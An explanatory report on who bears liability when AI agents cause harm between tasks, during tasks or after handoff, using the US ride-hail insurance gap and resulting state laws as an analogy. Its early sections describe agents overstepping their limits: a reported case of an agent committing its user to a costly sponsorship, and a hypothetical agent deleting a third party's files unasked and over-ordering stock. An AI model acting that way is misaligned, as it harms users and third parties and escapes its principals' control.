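# Who is responsible for an AI agent between tasks, during tasks and after handoff

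## Why does it matter what an AI agent was doing when it caused harm?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or code, with limited human involvement. Businesses use agents to keep accounts, answer customers, write programs and buy goods. When an agent causes a loss, a court may have to decide whether it falls on the company that made the model, the business that deployed the agent, the person or firm that set the task, or the victim. The answer can depend on whether the agent was waiting for work, was partway through a task, or had already finished and handed over its work.

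Definitions of "agent" differ in minor ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or passing work to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". A model on its own only takes in text or images and produces an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and code that developers wrap around a model so that it can browse the web, remember details and operate a computer. The distinction between model and scaffolding matters for liability because one company often trains the model and another writes the scaffolding.

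*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. A court can ask whether the person who acted on a chatbot's output took care, but when an agent causes the harm, there may be no such human decision to examine.

### How an agent comes to act with nobody watching

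In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design, in which an agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. They contrast it with agents that keep things such as memories, open commitments, permissions and login credentials from one task to the next.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, explains that an "always-on" agent is inactive most of the time. It starts work in response to an event, such as a timer going off, a message from another program, a background job ending or a person typing a request. The event enters a queue, a small program picks it up, and the agent starts what Anthropic calls a run: it does the work, saves a record of what happened and stops until the next event.

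Products on sale already work like this. In April 2026 Anthropic launched routines, which are saved instructions that its programming agent, Claude Code, can carry out on Anthropic's servers while the user's laptop is shut. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) begins "Every night at 2am" and has the agent take the top bug from a list, attempt a fix and submit a draft. According to Anthropic's documentation, a routine runs without approval prompts and can use every outside service the user has connected, except any the user removes when creating it. Its actions in those services appear under the user's name, so a colleague who receives a message at 2am may be unable to tell that the agent wrote it while the user was asleep.

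OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent with broad default access to its user's device, starts work that its owner never scheduled. The documentation page *Heartbeat migration* describes a job named "Proactive check" that the first setup switches on. By default, it runs every 30 minutes, once the agent is idle. The owner can change or delete the job, but if they leave it alone, the agent can start up to 48 times a day even when they ask for nothing.

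Larger firms have their own versions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes business agents that can run on a schedule, and mentions one that OpenAI's accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end accounts. The customer decides which tools and data each agent gets and which actions need approval. In September OpenAI added personal agents called Dots. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

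All of these products depend on standing permissions, meaning access or authority that outlasts the task it was given for. A cleaner who keeps the key after a one-off spring clean holds a standing permission. Software easily accumulates such permissions, and people forget them. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can "grant access long after the user intended it to lapse".

### The parties and what each controls

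The model provider trains the underlying model, tests it for safety, builds in limits and makes it available. It chooses the training data but rarely knows what a particular customer plans to use the model for. The deployer is the business that builds or configures an agent and puts it into service. It picks the tools, writes the agent's background instructions and decides which actions need a human's approval. The user is the person or firm that sets and words the agent's tasks, chooses which accounts to connect and decides how closely to watch the agent. Third parties are people who suffer harm but have no contract about the agent with the provider, deployer or user, and they control almost nothing.

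This account of who controls what draws on *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA convened more than 20 people from legal practice, universities, government and industry for the paper. Its list of actors is longer than the one here and has seven kinds: model developers, tooling providers (who supply, for example, software that lets an agent click around a web browser), platform providers (on whose platforms others build agents), system providers (who build the agents), deployers, end users and third parties. A working document in the annex lists nine by separating out the companies that supply and run the software that coordinates an agent's steps. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* includes a cloud provider among the companies that might share responsibility. One company can hold several of these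 roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and sells routines that run on it, so for routines it is both provider and deployer.

Official texts use the word "deployer" differently from this report. IMDA uses it for an enterprise that uses agents for its own purposes, and calls the business that builds the agent a "system provider". *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, likewise reserves "deployer" for a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, and excludes personal, non-professional use. If a software firm sells an agent to a shop, this report calls the software firm the deployer, while IMDA and the EU would give that name to the shop. A reader who misses this difference could assign a duty to the wrong company.

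Contracts settle many questions between the parties who sign them, but they help outsiders much less. IMDA explains that ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. If a deployer promises a user that the agent will never delete files, an outsider whose files the agent deletes generally cannot sue on that promise.

### Three phases and the moments that divide them

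Between tasks, the agent is on and has access to accounts or tools but is not working on a user request. A task starts when the agent takes up a request and ends when the agent finishes, stops or hands over. Handoff occurs when the agent passes finished work, or control of unfinished work, to a person or another agent. After handoff, the agent may be idle or busy with something else while its earlier work continues to have effects.

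Under these definitions, work is part of a task if somebody asked for it. Any event can start a run, in Anthropic's sense, so not every run is a task. When a programmer writes a routine to run at 2am and goes to bed, the run carries out the programmer's request, so it counts as a task even though the programmer is asleep. OpenClaw's half-hourly check comes from the setup process and answers no particular request, so if the agent goes beyond checking and changes something, it does so between tasks. Many cases will be harder to classify. For example, an owner who once wrote "keep an eye on my files" has asked for something, but it is unclear exactly what, or for how long.

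An agent can do things its user did not want while carrying out the user's task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was acting during a task, but the request covered getting into the event and not a large payment, so Yao wants courts to classify each stage of an interaction separately instead of putting a single label on the whole incident. That seems right, and it means that knowing a task was under way does not settle who is responsible. A court still has to compare the agent's conduct with the user's request.

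An agent's error and the harm it causes can also occur in different phases. A wrong figure in a document, for example, does no harm until somebody relies on it, perhaps weeks after the agent wrote it. Any rule that divides responsibility by phase therefore has to specify whether it goes by when the agent made the error or when the harm occurred.

### Liability and insurance in everyday cases

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, while coverage is an insurer's promise to pay for a loss. Someone who carelessly lets a bath overflow may be liable for damage to the downstairs neighbour's ceiling, whether or not any insurer will pay. If none will, the neighbour can recover only what that person can afford.

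Liability for accidents often rests on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper is probably liable if a customer slips on spilled oil left on the floor all morning, but probably not if the shopkeeper mopped it up at once. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. If a kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle and scalds its buyer, in many countries the manufacturer has to pay, however good its inspections were. Axios describes the choice between these two rules as a core dispute over AI agents.

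Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a parked car on the morning round, the bakery has to pay for the damage. If the driver had taken the van to the beach for the afternoon, which lawyers have long called a "frolic", the bakery might well not be liable. The idea that responsibility depends on what someone was doing at the time is therefore much older than AI, and Yao proposes extending it to agents that drift away from their instructions. The analogy is imperfect because the bakery is liable for a wrong that the driver committed, while an AI agent is not a legal person and so, on the usual view, cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

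When several insurers cover the same loss, their policies need an order of payment. Suppose a plumber floods a kitchen and does $120,000 of damage. The plumber's own policy is primary coverage, which pays first, up to its limit of $100,000. A policy that pays the other $20,000, above that limit, is excess coverage. Contingent coverage would pay only if the plumber's insurer refused the claim. Many liability policies also include a duty to defend, which requires the insurer to run and pay for the insured person's legal defence and can be worth more than the payout to a small firm facing a long lawsuit.

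### One day at a furniture importer

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory (the model provider) trains an AI model. A firm that sells bookkeeping software (the deployer) builds an agent on that model and offers it to customers. One customer (the user) is a furniture importer that connects the agent to its ordering account and to a folder it shares with its suppliers.

At 02:00, with no task pending, the agent tidies the shared folder and deletes a supplier's design files, costing the supplier $40,000. The supplier does business with the importer but has no contract with anyone about the agent, so it is a third party.

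At 10:00 an employee of the importer tells the agent to order 200 chairs. The agent orders 2,000, and the importer loses $90,000.

At 16:00 the agent drafts a customs form, and a clerk at the importer approves it. Three weeks later the form turns out to be wrong, and the importer has to pay a $25,000 penalty.

One agent has now cost two companies $155,000 in three losses, and the facts that bear on fault change between morning and afternoon. The supplier still has a good argument for making the same party pay whatever the time of day. The same laboratory, software firm and customer are behind all three losses, and the supplier's files are as lost as if someone had ordered their deletion.

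Nobody asked for the tidying at 02:00, so there is no instruction to judge it against. The importer can say that it was asleep and wanted nothing done, but it had connected the folder and left it connected. The software firm decided when the agent could start and whether it needed permission to delete files. The laboratory trained the model that chose those files, probably without knowing the folder existed.

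There is much less doubt about what somebody wanted from the order at 10:00. The requested quantity was 200, and the dispute will be over how it became 2,000. The model may have misread the message, or the software firm may have built an ordering tool that accepted ten times the requested quantity without requiring confirmation. This time the user suffers the loss, and the user's contract with the software firm may make users responsible for whatever their agents do.

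A clerk approved the customs form before it caused any harm, and the software firm will point to that approval. The importer may answer that it bought the agent so that its clerks would not have to work out every form again, and that a glance at the finished page would not have revealed the error. Whether the approval moves the loss onto the importer could depend on what the clerk was able to check, and on whether the relevant moment is the drafting, the approval or the penalty three weeks later.

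Insurance can widen the differences between the three events, because each insurer applies its own policy. After the deletion at 02:00, the importer's insurer might refuse to pay, arguing that the importer was not using the agent. The software firm's insurer might refuse because the agent was working in a customer's folder with access that the customer had granted. Both refusals could be correct under the two policies, which would leave no insurer to cover the supplier's claim. American ride-hail drivers faced a similar gap in coverage while they waited for a fare.

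## How did ride-hail drivers fall between two insurance policies?

Uber, Lyft and similar companies run apps that match passengers with people who drive their own cars for money. US law came to call such a business a transportation network company (TNC). Taxi operators generally had to carry commercial insurance that applied day and night, while most of the new drivers had only ordinary car insurance. According to the National Academies' *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), the companies at first argued that ordinary insurance was enough, because they only connected drivers with customers and so needed no insurance for the trips.

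### The livery exclusion

Most personal car policies contained a livery exclusion, a clause that let the insurer refuse claims arising while the driver used the car for hire. Drivers who charged strangers for rides usually lost their cover, while those who split the petrol money with colleagues on the way to work usually kept it, because most exclusions exempted car pools.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Transportation Network Company Insurance Principles for Legislators and Regulators* (2015), a white paper by US state insurance regulators, explains that insurers had priced personal policies for commuting and errands. Paid driving tends to mean more miles, busier streets and more people in the car who could be injured. If personal policies covered those claims, every other policyholder would help pay for them.

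In January 2013, the Personal Insurance Federation of California, whose members sold most of the state's personal car insurance, warned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that a standard policy would pay nothing if a private car had an accident while carrying passengers for a fee. The warning did not address accidents in an empty car whose driver was waiting for a fare.

### California's order of September 2013

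In 2012 the CPUC, which regulates hired cars other than taxis, tried to stop the services by sending cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations to Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar. In 2013 it let them keep operating under settlements while it wrote rules, and made sure each had at least $1 million of excess liability insurance.

The CPUC adopted the rules on 19 September 2013, making California the first state to regulate the business. Its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) required every TNC to hold at least $1 million of commercial liability insurance per incident for drivers "while they are providing TNC services". The insurance had to be available regardless of what the driver's own policy covered. The amount exceeded the $750,000 that the CPUC required for small charter vehicles and matched San Francisco's rule for taxis. In response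 to the insurers' warning, the commission reasoned that the new insurance would apply if a driver's personal policy did not.

For that to work, the $1 million policy had to start wherever the personal policy stopped, but the order never defined "providing TNC services". The closest it came was a passage about prearranged rides, which the CPUC later took to mean that services began when a driver accepted a match. A CPUC (2013) press release from the day of the decision fits that reading, since it describes the insurance as covering vehicles "in transit to or during a TNC trip". But in the same release, Commissioner Mark Ferron looked forward to coverage "at all times while these vehicles are operating on a commercial basis", which could easily include the wait for a fare. Some companies argued that services began only at the pickup, according to *Insurance and Transportation Network Companies*,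 a California Department of Insurance white paper for a public hearing in March 2014.

The department's paper divided a driver's time on the app into three periods. At the end of 2013 the insurance for each looked roughly like this:

| Period | What the driver is doing | Driver's personal policy | Company's $1 million policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | App on, waiting for a match | Depended on the wording of the livery exclusion | Companies denied that it applied |
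| 2 | Match accepted, driving to the pickup | Doubtful | Applied on the CPUC's reading; some companies disagreed |
| 3 | Passenger in the car | Usually excluded | Applied |

Period 1 closely resembles the time an AI agent spends between tasks. By June 2014, a child had died in a Period 1 crash, and the CPUC (2014) was proposing to require coverage in that period as well. It maintained that its order had clearly required coverage in Periods 2 and 3.

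### The death of Sophia Liu

At about 8 p.m. on 31 December 2013, a driver in San Francisco's Tenderloin district turned right at a red light and hit three people in the crosswalk. Six-year-old Sophia Liu (Sofia in some reports) died in hospital. Her mother and younger brother survived with serious injuries. *Chapter 389* (Kelly, 2014), a law review article on the insurance dispute, recounts that the driver told police he was trying to find a passenger through UberX, Uber's service for people driving their own cars. Sophia's mother later told state senators that the last thing she remembered was a smartphone lighting up the driver's face.

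Uber first said that the crash had not involved anyone "doing a trip on the Uber system". After police released the driver's name, the company confirmed that he was one of its "partners", closed his account and added that he was "not providing services on the Uber system" at the time. Autoblog (2014) printed both statements. The driver's account and Uber's could both be true, because he was looking for a fare but did not have one. They disagreed over whether looking for a fare counted as providing services.

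If the driver had been providing services, the $1 million policy applied. If not, the family had only his personal policy, which would have paid about $30,000 toward medical costs of about $500,000. In *Looking Back On The Impact Of The First Uber Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (Dolan, 2017), the family's lawyer recalled that the driver carried only the minimum insurance and had no other assets. California had set that minimum in 1974. In *AB 2293 (Bonilla)* (2014), an analysis of a bill on ride-hail insurance, California Senate Insurance Committee staff calculated that inflation alone would have raised the $30,000 to about $145,000.

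Uber later told state senators that there had been no insurance gap in this case, because the driver's personal insurer had paid the family. The shortfall arose because the personal policy was far too small, not because of the livery exclusion. The $30,000 payment left about $470,000 of medical bills, before any compensation for a child's death. Anyone trying to close the gap therefore had to decide how much insurance a waiting driver needed as well as who should provide it.

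The family sued Uber and the driver in late January 2014. VentureBeat lists wrongful death, negligence and negligent hiring among the claims. The San Francisco Bay Guardian's *Uber files defense in New Year’s Eve death of six-year-old girl* reports that Uber argued the driver was an independent contractor, had signed an agreement acknowledging this, and had no reason to be interacting with the app when he hit the family.

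Uber argued that the driver was a contractor, so it was not vicariously liable as an employer. It could have made the same argument if the driver had been carrying a passenger, but the family would have had much less need to defeat it, because the $1 million policy would have covered the driver's own liability. The period mattered less for whether Uber was legally at fault than for whether there was an insurer able to pay a large claim.

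No court ruled on the point in this case. In July 2015 the parties reached a tentative settlement (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber reaches tentative settlement in wrongful death lawsuit*), and the family asked the court to seal the terms to protect Sophia's brother, who was a minor. Uber had by then bought some insurance for waiting drivers, but it had continued to argue in court that it was not liable for the death (CBS San Francisco, 2015, *Family Of 6-Year-Old Girl Killed By Uber Driver In San Francisco*). Prosecutors had charged the driver with misdemeanour vehicular manslaughter, and that case was still open when the civil suit ended.

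### Was a waiting driver at work?

In March 2014 the state's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, called the companies, the insurers and the taxi trade to a hearing in Sacramento. Insurance Journal's *TNCs, Insurers Square Off at California Hearing* (2014) reports that Lyft's co-founder, John Zimmer, argued that a driver with the app on might be running a personal errand, in which case personal insurance should pay. An Uber representative later described Period 1 to senators as "personal drivers in personal vehicles". The companies also rejected the comparison with a taxi cruising for customers, because TNC drivers may not pick up people who hail them from the kerb and would waste petrol looking for them.

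The companies also worried about fraud. Sidecar's general counsel, Beth Stevens, warned of a "moral hazard", meaning that insurance can encourage the behaviour it pays for. If the company's policy applied whenever the app was on, drivers could leave it on all day, or falsely claim after a crash that it had been on. Lyft added that drivers might buy less insurance of their own.

Insurers and consumer groups replied that waiting drivers were more dangerous than ordinary motorists because they looked at their phones, sometimes with several ride-hail apps open, and drove extra miles. *Rideshare Questions Linger in California* (Insurance Journal, 2014) reports that insurers also claimed these drivers "hovered" in crowded districts to be first in line for a request. One state senator opened UberX during a committee meeting and watched the available cars circling the Capitol. An official from the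 state insurance department compared a waiting driver to a shop that is open and stocked but has no customers yet. On this view, the companies were already benefiting from waiting drivers, because passengers use an app that shows cars nearby.

I think the insurers had the better of the argument about risk, though on thin evidence.

Drivers who are parked with the app on are unlikely to hit anyone, so the cases that matter are those in which the car is moving, and some of those drivers will be looking for fares. A car without passengers has fewer people inside to injure, which is a reason for lower coverage limits, but it can injure a pedestrian just as badly. The companies objected that no data showed a need for more insurance in Period 1. Kelly points out that the data were missing partly because the companies had been unwilling to hand over their accident reports. A Colorado study published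 in January 2015 was inconclusive because it lacked credible figures on losses.

The fraud argument looks weaker. A company can see which drivers keep declining rides and cut off their access, and refusals already hurt a driver's rating. A liability policy also pays only for harm to others, so a driver who lied about the app would still have to pay to repair their own car. The errand problem was harder to answer, because whether the app was on did not reliably show whether a driver was working. Some drivers left it on while shopping, and others switched it off to avoid requests while racing to a district with higher fares.

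Taxi operators wanted ride-hail drivers to face the same rules they did. They testified that the time between fares was among the riskiest, and pointed out that independent taxi owners had to insure their cars around the clock even though they often used them for private trips. San Francisco taxi drivers paid about $9,500 a year for insurance. The ride-hail companies answered that most of their drivers worked part-time and could not afford commercial policies. According to Lyft, a third of its drivers worked five hours a week or less, and about a tenth worked more than 30.

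Estimates of the cost differed depending on who commissioned them. Pinnacle Actuarial Resources, working for an insurers' trade association, estimated that Period 1 coverage would cost $100 to $200 a year for someone who drove about 1,000 miles for a TNC. Full-time drivers would pay $1,000 to about $1,500 in Colorado and an additional $3,000 in San Francisco. Milliman, an actuarial firm working for Uber, calculated that waiting drivers added 70 cents to the average personal policy. The two results are compatible because Pinnacle estimated the cost to each ride-hail driver, while Milliman spread the cost over all motorists. The 70 cents is a small subsidy from each policyholder, but it would grow if more people drove for the apps.

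### Why contingent coverage left a hole

In mid-March 2014, a week or so before the hearing, Uber announced insurance for Period 1. It would pay up to $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in an accident and $25,000 for property damage. Lyft and Sidecar announced plans for similar coverage. Uber's coverage was contingent, meaning it paid only if the driver's personal insurer had denied the claim.

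Suppose a waiting driver with the minimum personal insurance hits a cyclist, whose treatment costs $80,000. The claim goes first to the driver's personal insurer. If that insurer accepts it, the cyclist gets $15,000, the minimum limit for one injured person, and the contingent insurer owes nothing because it pays only after a denial. If the personal insurer denies the claim and the contingent insurer accepts it, the cyclist gets $50,000. The cyclist is therefore better off if the personal insurer denies the claim, unless the contingent insurer denies it too.

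Whether a driver's personal insurer could refuse a claim depended on the wording of the policy's exclusions. California had nearly 100 car insurers, and the Department of Insurance listed six of their exclusions. One applied to a car "available for hire by the public", which could rule out cover in all three periods. Another applied only "while used to carry persons or property for a charge", so a driver waiting in an empty car might still have cover. Two drivers could therefore have identical accidents while waiting for a passenger, and only one of their personal insurers would have to pay.

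Each insurer also had a reason to say the other should pay. The personal insurer could argue that the driver was available for hire, and that the ride-hail company should bear the cost of its own business. The contingent insurer could reply that the personal insurer was wrong to deny the claim, because the exclusion did not mention waiting or because the driver was on an errand. If the driver had two apps open, a third insurer might join the dispute. The ride-hail companies held the records showing whether an app was on and whether it had made a match, so a personal insurer needed their help even to establish which period applied.

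The Department of Insurance thought it possible, though unlikely, that neither policy would apply, leaving victims with whatever the driver owned. The companies maintained that personal insurers very rarely denied claims. Even if that was true, it didn't help victims much, because contingent coverage paid only after a denial. If the driver had a minimum policy, the department noted, the insurer might pay its $30,000 limit instead of fighting over the exclusion. If Uber's new policy had existed on the night Sophia Liu died, it could have paid nothing because the driver's insurer had paid $30,000. Even the full $100,000 from Uber's policy would have covered only a fifth of the family's medical bills.

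Drivers had their own reasons to keep quiet about ride-hail work. Their personal insurer might cancel the policy if it found out, and someone hit by an ordinary-looking car might never learn that the driver had been waiting for a fare. The claim would then go through as a private accident, and the ride-hail company's insurer would never hear of it.

The duty to defend caused a further problem because it is broader than the duty to pay. As the National Academies explain, an insurer may have to defend a policyholder whenever a claim could fall within the policy. A personal insurer could therefore pay for a ride-hail driver's lawyers and later prove that the accident happened in a period its policy excluded. If it refused to defend the driver, it risked being wrong about the exclusion. The contingent insurer could wait for a formal denial before doing anything, and a driver facing a lawsuit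 might have no lawyer in the meantime.

Some personal insurers wanted the ride-hail company's insurer to have the whole duty to defend. The National Academies concluded that any solution needed clear rules on which insurer paid first and which had the sole duty to defend. State legislatures began to write such rules in 2014.

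## How did legislatures close the ride-hail gap?

Colorado legislated first, but an early version of its bill would have left the gap open. On 10 March 2014, ten weeks after the crash that killed Sophia Liu, the state Senate passed a version of Senate Bill 125 (SB 125) that treated driving as commercial only once a ride was requested, so a driver waiting for a fare would have counted as a private motorist. Insurance Journal's *Colorado Bill Would Exclude Uber Drivers Until Summoned* (2014) called this cutoff a "bright line" between private and commercial driving.

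The final law moved the line back to the moment a driver logged in to the app. It took effect on 5 June 2014, but some of its insurance duties began 90 days later and others on 15 January 2015, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Temporary Rules* (2014). Tetrault's *Insurance Implications of Ride-Sharing Services Offered by Transportation Network Companies*, a brief for an insurers' trade association, describes the interim rule, under which waiting drivers needed only contingent coverage until January. Uber had already bought such coverage, which had defects. From January the coverage had to be primary, with at least $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for all injuries in an accident and $30,000 for property damage. During a ride the minimum was $1 million.

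The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America's *Colorado’s New Ride Sharing Law Takes Effect* called SB 125 the first bill in the nation to close the gap. The law gave injured people an insurer that had to pay first, but it left room for disputes between insurers. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Registration* (2016), if two policies both cover a loss, the insurers split the claim "on a pro rata basis", which normally means in proportion to their limits. The next sentence calls this an "equal division". For a $30,000 claim under a $50,000 policy and a $25,000 policy, the proportional shares would be $20,000 and $10,000, while equal shares would be $15,000 each. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) also pointed out that Colorado had no rule on which insurer had to defend the driver.

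### California's bargain over the waiting driver

Assembly Member Susan Bonilla introduced California's Assembly Bill 2293 (AB 2293) in February 2014, and two insurers' associations sponsored it. The Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2014) lists State Farm, the Teamsters union and an association of consumer attorneys among its supporters. Uber, Lyft and Google opposed it. The ride-hail companies thought its requirements for them were too strict, while several taxi groups opposed it because they thought those requirements were too lenient.

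Most of the bargaining concerned how much insurance a waiting driver needed. After his hearing in March, the insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, recommended $1 million of primary coverage from the moment a driver turned on the app. Kelly recounts that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also proposed $1 million, then in July cut its Period 1 proposal to $300,000 of excess coverage. Bonilla continued with her bill partly because of doubts about whether the commission had authority to settle the question.

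The bill's own figure went up before it came down:

| Version of AB 2293 in 2014 | Primary coverage in Period 1 | Above the primary limit | Most insurance for injuries in one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50/100/30 | Nothing specified | $100,000 |
| 2 July | $750,000 | Company assumes the driver's remaining liability | $750,000 |
| 20 August | 100/300/50 | $1 million excess policy | $1.3 million |
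| Final | 50/100/30 | $200,000 excess policy | $300,000 |

The July draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2293* (2014) went furthest. It would have made the company take on all of a waiting driver's liability above $750,000. A victim would not have needed to prove that the driver was an employee, which Uber was contesting in the Liu family's lawsuit. By 20 August the bill had replaced this unlimited duty with a $1 million excess policy, which the companies could at least price because it had a limit.

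The ride-hail companies still thought the insurance requirement was too much. They had at first wanted drivers to need only the legal minimum for personal insurance until they were matched with a passenger. An insurance broker estimated that the $750,000 requirement would have cost the companies 30 to 35 per cent more than policies that didn't cover Period 1, the time before a match. Uber's representative told senators that "Colorado has it right", since Colorado required no excess policy. One senator suggested that drivers should buy the additional coverage themselves so that technology companies could keep their cash.

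The California Legislature amended the bill on 20, 22 and 26 August. Uber and Lyft then dropped their opposition and supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft, Legislature Give Nod to California Rideshare Bill* (2014). The Senate passed it 30 to 4 and the Assembly 67 to 0, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September (Insurance Journal, 2014).

The ride-hail companies got a much lower coverage requirement. The insurers kept what they called a "firewall", which stopped ride-hail claims from reaching ordinary personal policies. It protected them equally well whether the ride-hail policy paid $300,000 or $1 million, so they could concede the amount. People whom waiting drivers might injure had more at stake in the amount than either industry did, and they bore most of the loss from the compromise.

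### How the California law handled a claim

The final text of California's *AB 2293* (2014) replaced the CPUC's undefined phrase "providing TNC services" with events in the app. The lower limits apply from log-on until the driver accepts a ride. The $1 million limit applies from acceptance until the ride ends or the driver completes the transaction in the app, whichever is later. The lower limits then apply again until the driver accepts another ride or logs off. Because Periods 2 and 3 have the same liability limit, the statute combines them, but it adds $1 million of uninsured and underinsured motorist coverage while a passenger is in the car.

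Because app events are timestamped, nobody has to work out whether a driver was looking for a fare or going to buy milk. The company's coverage applies either way if the app was on. This rule is clear, but it handles some cases badly. Consumer groups and Rhode Island's insurance department worried that a driver who forgets to switch off the app would lose personal coverage for a family trip. A driver who switches it off to race to a busier district is outside the ride-hail rules.

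AB 2293 made the company's coverage primary and forbids making it depend on a denial by the personal insurer. Before the change, a victim could be better off if the driver's insurer refused to pay. The cyclist with $80,000 of medical bills might have received only $15,000 from a waiting driver's personal policy. Under AB 2293, the cyclist receives the full $80,000, with $50,000 from the primary policy and $30,000 from the excess policy.

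In Period 1, the insurer providing the required coverage is "the only insurer having the duty to defend", so a driver facing a lawsuit knows which insurer must defend the case. The wording for the period after a match is weaker because it gives that insurer "the duty" but omits "only". The NAIC thought that parts of the law could still require two insurers to share the defence if a personal policy expressly covered ride-hail work.

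AB 2293 ended the disputes over livery exclusions by reversing the default. Under the law, a personal policy provides no coverage while the app is on unless it expressly covers ride-hail driving. This protects insurers even if they didn't consider ride-hailing when they wrote their policies. Section 5443 of the law also overrides the state's general rules on which of several policies pays first.

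Drivers who still believed that their own insurance covered ride-hail driving would have been at risk, so the law requires companies to tell them in writing that it does not, and that it will not pay for damage to their own cars either. Drivers must carry proof of ride-hail insurance and show it after an accident.

Under the law, the company or the driver can buy the primary coverage, or they can combine policies. Legislators wanted to leave room for the hybrid policies that several insurers were developing, which added ride-hail coverage to a personal policy. The NAIC said full commercial insurance for carrying passengers typically cost $5,000 to $7,000 a year, whereas the insurer USAA planned to cover waiting drivers in Colorado for about $6 to $8 a month on top of a personal policy. California had approved products from Farmers and Metromile for the pre-match period by the time AB 2293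 came into force on 1 July 2015, according to the California Department of Insurance's *New insurance rules for ride-share companies and drivers take effect today* (2015).

Letting drivers buy the insurance could easily have created another gap, because a driver might miss a payment or buy a policy that did not cover ride-hail work. A company that relies on a driver's policy therefore has to verify it. If the policy lapses, whatever the reason, the company must provide the required coverage "beginning with the first dollar of a claim". The company must always maintain the $200,000 excess policy itself.

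Establishing what the app was doing at the time of a crash still requires the company's records. The July draft required companies to cooperate with other insurers and give them the dates and times of accidents. The final law added "the precise times" at which the driver logged on and off. These times mattered most to personal insurers, who can use them to check whether the firewall applies. They do not show whether the driver had accepted a ride, which determines whether the limit is $50,000 or $1 million. The drafters did not list the time of acceptance, the fact that mattered most to a badly injured pedestrian, but the general duty to exchange information probably covers it, since the listed items are only examples.

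Virginia's law of February 2015 presumed that the ride-hail company's coverage was still in force if the app failed while a driver was on the way to a pickup or drop-off. A missing record alone therefore could not cause the driver to be treated as a private motorist.

### The 2015 model bill

In the first three months of 2015, legislators in at least 36 states introduced ride-hail bills. Chamness, who led the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, called the fight "a contentious state-by-state battle". Insurers and ride-hail companies faced the prospect of repeating California's negotiations dozens of times, with a different result in each state.

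In late March Uber and a group of insurers released the *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* (2015) for legislatures to copy. Uber published a joint letter bearing its own name and those of Lyft, Allstate, State Farm, Farmers, USAA and three insurers' associations. The bill kept much of California's design. Coverage was primary and began when the driver logged on. The minimum rose to $1 million when the driver accepted a ride, and either the driver or the company could buy the coverage. If the driver's policy had lapsed or fell short of the requirements, the company's insurer had to pay from the first dollar and defend the claim.

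The differences favoured the companies on cost, with a Period 1 minimum of 50/100/25 and no excess policy. In place of the firewall, the model bill allowed personal insurers to exclude all coverage while the app was on. It did not presume that personal policies covered ride-hail driving or that they excluded it, so the wording of an individual policy could still matter. Companies had to warn drivers that their own insurance "might not" cover them. An insurer that paid an excluded claim by mistake gained a right to recover money from the insurer that should have covered it, which gave personal insurers less reason to withhold payment during a dispute.

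The model was more specific than California about records. Companies and insurers had to share a driver's log-on and log-off times for the 12 hours before and the 12 hours after an accident. If asked, drivers had to tell the police, insurers and others directly involved whether they had been logged on or on a ride.

The bill also contained a provision that had little to do with insurance, which said that unless a written contract provided otherwise, a ride-hail company "shall not be deemed to control, direct or manage" the cars or drivers connected to its network. Control is one of the main factors courts consider when deciding whether a business is vicariously liable for a worker. The companies accepted a duty to ensure that insurance existed, and in return they gained an argument against paying anything beyond it. California's law had no such provision and expressly left companies open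 to claims above the required coverage.

Six jurisdictions had already legislated by then. Their Period 1 limits were similar, according to the model bill's accompanying notes: 50/100/30 in California, Colorado and Utah, and 50/100/25 in Illinois, Virginia and the District of Columbia. But they had not yet agreed that the company's coverage should pay first. In Illinois, Virginia and the District, the coverage a company had to provide for waiting drivers was still contingent or secondary, at least in some circumstances, according to the NAIC's survey.

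The NAIC adopted its white paper on 31 March 2015, within days of the model bill's release. The paper recommended that laws define each period, leave no gaps between them and make the duty to defend clear. It called full-time coverage for all ride-hail activity the "ideal" solution, though the NAIC did not think commercial policies bought by drivers were realistic at existing prices. Unlike the model bill, the paper also recommended that companies notify a driver's personal insurer while approving the driver, which would have made it much harder to drive for Uber without the insurer knowing. It went further than the bill on types of coverage too, recommending uninsured-motorist coverage equal to the liability coverage, and physical damage coverage for the driver's own car.

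The white paper describes one problem without offering a solution. Drivers could have several apps open at once, and the rules made each company's coverage primary while its app was on. A driver waiting with two apps open might therefore have two primary insurers, each able to argue that the other should pay.

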